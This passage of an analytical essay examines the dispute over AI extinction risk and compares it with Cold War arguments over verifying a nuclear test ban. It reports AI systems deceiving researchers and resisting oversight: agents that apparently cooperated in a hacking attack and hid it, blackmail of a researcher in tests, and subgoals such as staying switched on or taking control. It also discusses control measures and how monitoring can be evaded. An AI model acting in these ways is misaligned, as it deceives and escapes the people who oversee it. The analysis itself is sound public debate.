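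Hinton replies that a machine does not need such a drive to be dangerous. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which he imagined an AI tasked with reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that its makers did not mean this, but Hinton says today's systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they are given, not with human well-being. They may therefore develop their own subgoals that help with almost any task, such as staying switched on or taking control. AI safety researchers call this tendency "instrumental convergence".

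Hinton's reply applies to LeCun's design too. A machine that searches through many plans will find some that score well for reasons its designers did not foresee, and a better planner will find more of them. Bengio agrees with LeCun that current designs are the wrong ones. In 2025 he founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop AI that explains and predicts but does not act on goals of its own. But he does not count on companies switching to a safer design in time. LeCun may well be right that safe designs are possible, but companies are meanwhile connecting language models to the internet and letting them act.

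In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do. He blamed the "sandboxes", the sealed-off computer environments meant to contain them, which he called leaky and horribly designed. He considers such incidents "totally preventable".

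Hinton reads the same incident differently. He accepts that OpenAI had told the agents to find a way to exploit a software flaw, but says that the agents also worked out how to cooperate and deceived the researchers to hide what they had done. If so, they did more than anyone asked. In late September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of them after it had added safeguards. LeCun could still be right that a competent company would have prevented all of these hacks, but that is little reassurance if one of the leading companies twice failed to do so.

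LeCun and Hinton disagree less about the remedy than they seem to. LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, provided there are proper safety standards. Jets are safe partly because regulators do not let airlines fly a design that has not passed their tests. Hinton wants similar checks for AI, with independent evaluators testing models much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks drugs.

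### Jordan on science fiction and bad engineering

Jordan criticizes an earlier step in the argument, the idea of superintelligence itself, though he does not call it absurd. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it is a science-fiction term, harmless as an occasional topic of conversation but very harmful once it dominates public debate. He sees AI as an economic and social phenomenon, in which useful systems depend on markets, institutions and users.

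In Jordan's summary, Hinton argues that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They can then make as many copies as they like and combine what the copies learn, which would lead to exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan says none of these steps is credible.

At least one of them is ordinary practice, since companies training a large model run many identical copies on different data and merge what each has learned, which people cannot do with their brains. Jordan has a stronger case about the brain, which neuroscientists are far from understanding, and about exponential growth, which does not follow from copying alone. But the extinction warning depends on AI being better than people at particular things, such as hacking, persuasion and scientific research, and this requires neither brain-like AI nor exponential growth.

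Jordan blames the Hugging Face attack on bad engineering. He says chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong. He thinks OpenAI was running rather stupid experiments, letting its agents do what they wanted and encouraging them, and that people who expect doom were delighted to make the result sound frightening.

This is a good criticism of OpenAI, but it doesn't count against the warning. Bad engineering can cause a catastrophe, and people who fear one expect rushed companies to build carelessly. Chemical engineers also learned much of their discipline from plants that blew up, which was possible because people survived to rebuild. Jordan's comparison shows at most that a disciplined industry could avoid such accidents.

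### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even very capable AI will change the world slowly enough for people to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between new AI methods, products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve in months, but hospitals, courts and banks take years or decades to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence. In one of their examples, factories gained little from electric motors for almost forty years, until owners rebuilt the factories around them.

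Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that a clever system has little power until people give it some, and that people will give it consequential work only after it has performed well at smaller jobs. A system that took its instructions as literally as the carbon dioxide machine would fail at those jobs long before anyone put it in charge of the atmosphere. They also argue that companies can control AI as they control other risky software, with audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs.

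They also doubt that developers can make a model safe through training alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a user who wants to advertise shoes from one who wants to steal a password, so the better defense is in email systems and banks. They therefore favor policies that help society withstand AI's failures over policies that keep powerful models in a few hands.

LeCun also relies on gradual progress. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs the case he made on the Lex Fridman podcast. He argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. In his view, if someone uses AI to manipulate people, each person's AI assistant will block the messages as a spam filter would. He also argues that nobody will keep a decisive lead, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry.

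The usual reply is that slow adoption does not protect people from systems that can act without being adopted. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face from outside while OpenAI was still testing them. Gradual progress does not rule out sudden accidents either. The Bravo shot surprised its designers almost nine years after the first American nuclear test.

Some researchers also expect that people will have much less time to adapt. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human preferences, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

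The word "irreversible" matters most because societies usually adapt to a technology by learning from accidents, and extinction would leave nobody to learn. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further, comparing permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. That standard is too strict, since nobody can guarantee that for any technology. But he has identified a gap in the argument from history, which relies on disasters that people survived.

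### Present harms and company interests

The last objection is about the effects of the warning. In 2023 Ng said some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thought lobbyists were using the fear to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. Jordan calls the companies' requests for a slowdown "theater". He thinks they want to look responsible before they sell shares to the public, and that "saving humanity" would give them an excuse for missing quarterly targets.

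Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of language models, makes a related charge against people who believe the warnings. He argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI could kill everyone. He thinks the resulting concentration of power is highly dangerous in itself.

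LeCun takes almost the opposite view of the financial effect, telling Forlini that such talk is bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The talk may both attract investors and repel the public, but nobody in this argument offers a measurement of either effect.

The people who issue the warnings differ in their motives. When Ng made his accusation, Hinton pointed to his own departure from Google, an unlikely step for someone trying to help a company's marketing. Marcus thinks that at least some of the companies really believe AI could kill everyone. So does Cal Newport, a computer scientist who calls superintelligence a fairy tale and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he allows that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have played a part in the Hugging Face affair.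 But the more he talks to sources close to the companies, the more he thinks that sincere futurist beliefs drive much of the companies' irresponsible behavior.

The claim that the warnings distract people from present harms is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments could not measure the priorities of legislators, who have limited time and might well neglect one problem for another.

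### Skeptics who want a limit

Marcus rejects the case for extinction for a different reason from LeCun's. He presumes that machines will eventually become superintelligent, but doubts that they could kill everyone even if they tried, because people are spread across the world, vary genetically and would fight back. Such a war might cause casualties, he writes, but would not wipe out the species. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how superintelligence and a motive would lead to the death of every person. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best attempt so far, but finds it unconvincing.

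Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people cannot predict the method a much more intelligent opponent would use, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose but cannot predict the winning moves. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because failing to find a workable method could never count against it. Someone who accepts Marcus's argument may still fear that humanity will survive under permanent AI control, and surveys often ask about that outcome and extinction together.

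Marcus supports limits on AI even though he thinks extinction is unlikely. In Marcus (2026), *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he writes, "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." "P(doom)" is slang among AI researchers for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He fears AI-generated pathogens, attacks on critical infrastructure and wars started by AI-generated disinformation. His main complaint is that language models are too unreliable to trust with so much power, not that they are too clever. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, untrustworthy AI until someone finds a way to make it reliable, and the United States to make a deal with China.

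LeCun opposes slowing development, and in Seoul he said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Marcus, his fellow skeptic, doubts anyone knows how to make the models reliable. Like LeCun, Ng has fought restrictions on building models. Narayanan and Kapoor favor some regulation but not limits on who may have powerful AI. Jordan wants better engineering and distrusts companies that ask for regulation while hoping to control it.

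LeCun and Ng are therefore counter-entrepreneurs in the full sense, since they reject both the warning and the limit. Marcus is closer to Bloomfield's competitor entrepreneur, since he wants a limit of his own. An official who counts him among the opponents of a pause because he rejects the extinction warning would misread him. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, also separates the two questions. In the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker promises to explain the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

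### Old predictions

Some predictions made in this dispute are now old enough to check. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Contrary to his prediction, language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun can reply that describing an event in words is easier than predicting it from a camera, and he still says that robots need a completely new kind of AI.

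Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. In a February 2025 commentary listed in Fortune's *Gary Marcus*, he argued that pure scaling (making models larger and training them on more data) had failed to produce human-level general AI. That September he wrote a *New York Times* essay with a title about the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence finally breaking (Simanaitis, 2025, *Rethinking A.I. Part 1*).

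Marcus's narrow claim about scaling is defensible, because much of the later progress came from new training methods and letting models use tools. But anyone who took the essays to mean that progress would stall was wrong. A year after the *Times* essay, he was writing about AI's proofs in fluid dynamics and urging a boycott. His complaint that models are unreliable has held up much better.

Hinton, one of the scientists who warn about AI, made a well-known prediction that failed. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in the autumn of 2026, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 American training programs offered a record number of radiology places. AI reads many kinds of scans well, but radiologists do much more than read scans, and hospitals, insurers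 and regulators change slowly. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goal, unless its designers prevented it. Ma mentions cases in which AI systems tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened their task. The best-known examples come from tests set in fictional companies, where the experimenters deliberately left the models few other options. These tests show that the behavior can occur, but they don't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use.

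None of these predictions was about extinction. LeCun and Marcus underestimated how fast models would improve, and Hinton overestimated how fast a profession would change, so a reader could reasonably trust the skeptics less on AI's abilities and the pessimists less on its effects.

### How AI researchers divide

Researchers have published very different estimates of the danger. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two of the highest estimates from people who have worked at the leading AI companies, those of Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a halt, gives Bengio's and Amodei's estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted his own estimate in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who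 had just resigned and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023 | Below 1% | "Doom" | None given |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None given |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | None given |
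| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Williams, 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99% or more | Existential catastrophe | None given |

The estimates differ by far more than the factor of two that separated Pauling from the Atomic Energy Commission on carbon-14. Part of the spread arises because people are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of control or some other catastrophe, and that the estimates depend heavily on what people assume about the pace of progress and how governments respond. Amodei and Hubinger might agree completely and still give different numbers, but no difference in definitions could reconcile LeCun with Yampolskiy.

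Surveys show what less famous researchers think. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those it had invited. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", 1,321 respondents gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. In the same survey, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

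In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts for the reasons behind their views on existential risk instead of for probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Only 87 reached the last third of the survey.

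Field found two groups of beliefs that tended to go together. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off if it behaved badly, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that might become uncontrollable and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

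The two groups overlapped more than these labels suggest. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They presumably think the risk is exaggerated but still deserves work, a position rarely heard in public debate.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the ideas were more worried. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought that people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity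 with the research than from disagreement with it.

That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so knowledge accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from the fellowship program that supported Field's work. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short articles, three of them warnings, and none clearly changed respondents' minds. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could attribute their concern to ignorance too.

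A low response rate can badly distort such surveys. If half of all AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, and worried researchers are twice as likely to respond, two thirds of the answers will come from worried people. The bias could also go the other way if irritated skeptics were more eager to answer. Estimates can differ greatly depending on who takes part. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their average estimate was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' average.

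These surveys took place before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. In Field's, 42 percent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 percent thought that existing methods could produce it. Opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026) reports, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of respondents in a newer survey of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Response bias could inflate that figure too, and researchers can want a slowdown without expecting extinction, as Marcus's position shows.

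### What the two sides disagree about

In a study first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues tried to find where the experts' reasoning diverges. They took nearly eight years of Lex Fridman podcast episodes and used language models to break each guest's arguments about AI into premises. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and then compared optimists with pessimists. The guests reached 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about extinction.

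The study separates basic disagreements from those that would disappear if the two people settled another disagreement. About 40 percent of the basic disagreements over extinction concerned causes, such as whether a designed machine could acquire drives of its own, and 26 percent concerned forecasts. Another 19 percent concerned current facts, although these made up almost 39 percent of the premises. Only 11 percent concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

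No measurement could have settled the moral part of Pauling and Teller's quarrel over fallout. Researchers could in principle settle more of the AI dispute by testing whether models acquire dangerous subgoals or measuring how quickly defenses improve. But Koçak and colleagues point out that in an earlier project, experts who spent months discussing the evidence with their opponents hardly converged.

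The podcast study has limits. One host chose all the guests, and some of them were not AI researchers. Language models did the sorting, though two people checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. People also tend to leave their values unstated, so the models may have missed some disagreements about values, even though their task included filling in unstated premises.

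### Interests on both sides

Nearly everyone prominent in this dispute has something to gain from being right. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build the kind of AI that he says must replace language models. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies and joined Amazon's board in 2024. Marcus has criticized language models for years, including in a newsletter he sells subscriptions to. Jordan has no comparable company, but he holds a research chair in France devoted to markets and learning, the approach he thinks the industry should take.

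Those who warn of extinction have interests too. Amodei and Altman run companies that could gain if strict rules kept out smaller competitors. Safety researchers' jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously, and Marcus estimates that people worried about doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. Hinton and Bengio have staked their reputations on the warning. Jordan suspects that young employees who resign in protest enjoy the attention and keep their stock options. Marcus also thinks Coxon exaggerates, but he defends him against attacks on his character and notes that Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic.

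Motives explain little about who says what. Altman and Zuckerberg both have fortunes tied to AI, yet Altman has supported a slowdown and Zuckerberg has played down fears of runaway AI. Jordan can explain a company's warning as theater, and a critic of the industry could as easily attribute the company's reassurance to greed. If self-interest can explain either statement, it is not evidence for which one is true. Whether LeCun is right about world models does not depend on his having a company, nor does Hinton's argument about subgoals depend on who pays him.

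A speaker's motives matter more when outsiders cannot check the claim. Eisenhower could not check Teller and Lawrence's forecast of a completely clean bomb, and the public cannot inspect a model that a company has not released. In such cases it is sensible to ask what the speaker stands to gain, but an independent check is better. The independent evaluators Hinton proposes would provide one for AI, and would also address Jordan's complaint that the companies want to control their own regulation.

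## Whether a limit can be checked and whether rivals would keep it

Independent checks are much harder to arrange between rival governments than between a company and its evaluators, and opponents of limits base a second argument on this difficulty. They may agree that a limit would be good if everyone kept it, but they expect rivals to cheat undetected, so that only the honest countries would stop.

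This argument helped keep the 1963 treaty from banning underground tests. Most people involved at the time thought seismologists could not reliably monitor underground explosions, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that monitoring turned out to be significantly better than key advisers had said.

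### One explosion and 170 control posts

A deep underground explosion can trap all its radioactivity, leaving a seismic wave as the only sign that reaches other countries. When scientists began to study the problem in early 1958, their only example was the Rainier shot, a 1.7-kiloton device that the United States had fired in a Nevada tunnel on September 19, 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles away. After an outcry from scientists, the commission changed the figure to about 2,300 miles, the distance to a station in Alaska. The new figure was doubtful too, because the Alaskan record for that day shows many other signals of about the same size.

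Monitors have to detect a signal and then identify it as an explosion. Identification was harder. According to the appendices in Lay, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, existing American instruments could detect nearly all underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify them as nuclear. In April 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions of one or two kilotons. Teller objected, fairly, that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion.

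American, British and Soviet scientists, with colleagues from allied countries, met in Geneva that July and August as the Conference of Experts. They accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first wave should lift the ground at some stations and lower it at others.

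The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts and wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations for underground tests. Western scientists replied that someone at such a station could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of RAND calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. His network would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

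The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan. That system would still leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that looked like 5-kiloton explosions. The Western delegates wanted to inspect every unidentified event on site, and the Soviet delegates wanted a veto over each inspection.

In October, Teller told Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, that inspections would achieve little. *Note From Gray to Goodpaster* records Teller as saying that the network could place an event only within an area ten miles by ten, and that inspectors would have to drill to find radioactivity. He put the chance of any one hole finding it at about 1 in 40,000. These odds fit a target about 260 feet across if the inspectors drill at random. Real inspectors would look first for roads, tunnels and disturbed ground, so his figure was too pessimistic, but he was right that a suspicious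 seismic signal would not lead them straight to the evidence.

### What the Nevada tests of 1958 changed

Just before the diplomatic talks opened on October 31, the United States ran another test series in Nevada, Hardtack II. Eight of the explosions were underground, but only two, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave seismic data good enough to judge the Geneva network. American analysts concluded from these two that underground explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. They also lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.

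A change of 0.19 matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. American estimates at the time put the number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union at about 100 a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.0. The smaller the earthquake that a 5-kiloton explosion resembles, the more earthquakes monitors will confuse it with.

In January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network's threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Teller had already told Strauss that tests as large as 20 kilotons could pass "undetected", according to the *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*. Teller's claim overstated the finding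 because the new threshold was for identifying an explosion, and monitors can detect a signal without being able to tell what made it.

Soviet delegates at first refused to discuss the data because the instruments were not the type specified in Geneva. They later made the better objection that the Americans' average made the explosions look weaker than they were. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had calibrated their instruments well enough to measure magnitude, and the average included some in a "shadow zone" 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers from the explosions, where the structure of the earth's interior weakens the waves.

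The dispute also depended on how magnitude relates to yield. Seismologists use the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. Each additional unit of magnitude corresponds to a seismic wave ten times as large. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the rock around the bomb and the rock that the waves cross. Richards and Zavales give three versions of the formula, in which magnitude 4.75 corresponds to very different yields.

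| Formula | Based on | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | Romney's early work, about 1960 | 19 kilotons |
| *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | Later Nevada tests, published 1981 | About 10 kilotons |
| *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | Main Soviet test site, published 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

In early 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts thought this would allow both countries to test up to about 20 kilotons. It would actually have limited the Soviet Union to 2.5 kilotons at the site it later used most, and the United States to about 10 kilotons in Nevada.

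An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. Soviet scientists reported that it shook the ground as much as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would in Nevada. Albert Latter, Richard's brother and Teller's co-author, said he did not accept the claim because it came without confirming details. Richards and Zavales think the claim was about right.

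### How a cavity muffles a bomb

Albert Latter also found the best-known way to cheat, called decoupling, which is to explode the bomb in a very large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, rock is packed tightly around the bomb, and the explosion melts and crushes it, sending out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy heats the gas instead, and the pressure spreads over the whole wall. If the pressure is low enough, the rock moves slightly and springs back, and the waves are much weaker.

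The pressure depends on the yield divided by the volume of the cavity, so doubling the yield requires twice the volume to keep the pressure the same. By Latter's rule, the pressure on the cavity wall should be at most half the pressure from the weight of the rock above. At a depth of one kilometer in salt, that limit is roughly 100 times atmospheric pressure. A one-kiloton explosion would produce about that pressure in a cavity 50 meters across, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

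In 1959 Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more likely. Late that year Latter and Bethe presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva. Bethe, who wanted a ban, recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", since it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviet side asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to break it.

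American scientists then tested the theory in Project Cowboy, using chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine. They fired eight charges in spherical cavities and nine packed tightly in salt. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* reports that the best cavity shots produced seismic waves weaker than those from the packed charges by a factor of 100. On December 3, 1966, they fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton nuclear explosion, in a salt cavity left by an earlier bomb in Mississippi. The cavity weakened its seismic waves by a factor of about 72. Denny and Goodman (1990) confirmed this figure when they reanalyzed the data in *A case study of the seismic source function*.

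Dividing a test's yield by the factor gives roughly the size monitors would see. With Latter's factor of 300, a 20-kiloton test would look like one of 0.07 kilotons. With Sterling's factor of 72, it would look like one of 0.28 kilotons, which is four times as large and so easier to detect.

But Latter was closer than the gap between the two factors suggests, because they measure different things. His 300 compared a bomb in a salt cavity with one packed in tuff, the soft volcanic rock of the Nevada site. Sterling's 72 compared a cavity explosion with a packed one, both in salt, and the matching figure from Cowboy is 100. To get from 100 to 300, scientists assumed that a packed explosion gives a much weaker signal in salt than in tuff. The Gnome shot of December 1961 contradicted that assumption. Its 3 kilotons in New Mexico salt produced larger signals than the 5-kiloton Logan shot had in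 tuff, though the waves may also have traveled better from the New Mexico site.

The 20-kiloton example is also only a calculation. A 5-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of about 900 meters needs a spherical cavity 73 meters across, so 20 kilotons would need one about 116 meters across. The National Research Council reports that experts generally agree decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons. The largest known attempt was a Soviet test of 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, Kazakhstan, in 1976. The cavity was 74 meters across, too small for full decoupling, and the signal fell only by a factor of 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

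### Which doubts held up

The critics were right in 1959 that decoupling works and that the first-motion method was a poor way to identify explosions because background noise often hides which way the ground moved first. The Gnome explosion gave them further support. Its signals implied a depth of 130 kilometers, when the true depth was about 350 meters, and anyone relying on that estimate would have called it an earthquake.

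Romney's estimate was badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the Soviet Union and China had about zero earthquakes a year that could be mistaken for explosions. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated how strong a signal an explosion gives. Like nearly everyone else, he had also judged the problem by the methods available at the time.

The best new method for telling earthquakes from explosions compares two kinds of wave. Earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions of similar size do. One group found in 1963 that most earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from comparable explosions. In a later study of events above magnitude 4.5, 90 percent were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and the surface-wave method identified the rest.

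Much of this progress came from the argument over the ban. Before 1960 the US government spent about $700,000 a year on basic seismology. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year, and Congress provided it. The money paid for about 125 standardized stations around the world. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level that American negotiators had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network, which Richards and Zavales estimate would have been about ten times better.

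Decoupling, or muffling a test by setting it off in a cavity, has also become less useful. A fully muffled one-kiloton test looks like an unmuffled explosion of about 15 tons, and modern instruments can detect an explosion that small at the Russian Arctic test site. Cavities also muffle high-frequency waves much less than low-frequency ones, and nearby stations now record high frequencies well. The National Research Council's seismologists judged that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly hide tests of 1 to 10 kilotons this way.

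Smaller tests remain hard to detect. On September 30, 2026, the US government set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled explosion, the kind of test that American officials accuse China of conducting in secret, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. Rombach and Wirth, in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, treat the accusation as unconfirmed.

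### Why the critic has the easier task

Someone who says that rivals could cheat needs to describe only one method that might work, while a defender of the ban has to show that monitors would catch every method or that the ones they missed would not matter. In his talk with Gray, Teller mentioned decoupling, ocean tests that nobody could trace to a country, and tests in space behind the moon or a third of the way to the sun. He spent about a sentence on each, but seven years passed between Latter's calculation on decoupling and a nuclear test of it.

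In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, accepted this burden of proof. It found that seismic networks could identify ordinary explosions below one kiloton but could not support a treaty at that level, because monitors must be able to defeat any credible attempt at evasion, and a country might hide a small decoupled test behind a large mining blast. The agency acknowledged that deciding which attempts are credible, and how much risk to accept, is partly a political judgment. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* sets a stricter standard, calling a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology can give absolute assurance about very small explosions.

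A country planning a secret decoupled test has to get everything right, although Teller wrote in 1958 that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage." The country must dig an enormous hole without anyone noticing, keep radioactive gas from escaping and trust everyone involved to stay quiet. It must also rely on calculations that have been wrong before. Scientists expected the cavity in the Sterling test to weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 125, but the actual factor was 72. Computer models later adjusted to fit Sterling gave a factor of 50 to 65 for the Azgir test, which was four or five times too high.

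Most weapon programs also need several tests, and each one adds to the risk of being caught. In 1960 American negotiators proposed inspecting about 30 percent of unidentified events. A country that carried out five secret tests would then have an 83 percent chance of having inspectors visit at least one of the sites. The inspectors might still fail to find the evidence, but few governments would be comfortable with those odds.

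Experts also disagreed about how much a country could gain by cheating undetected. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, told Gray that the American lead in weapon design meant little because the Soviet Union could already destroy the largest American cities. By the same reasoning, a few secret Soviet tests would not have changed much. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, wrote after the same trip that secret Soviet testing during an American halt could do extremely serious and possibly fatal damage to US security.

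The Soviet Union openly broke the moratorium when it resumed testing in September 1961. It had clearly been preparing for some time, and a panel under Bethe concluded that it had done much of the research for the new tests during the pause. American laboratories were not even allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like a plan to resume. The Soviet preparations are better evidence for distrust than any theory about hiding tests in underground cavities. Seismometers could not have detected the research, because design work makes no seismic waves.

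### A pause and the lead over China

In the AI dispute, people who expect a rival to cheat usually mean China. President Trump and many others argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. This is a strong argument against a pause by one country. If the American lead were six months, a year's pause would leave American companies six months behind. The argument is weaker against an agreement that China also signs, because opponents then have to argue that China would cheat.

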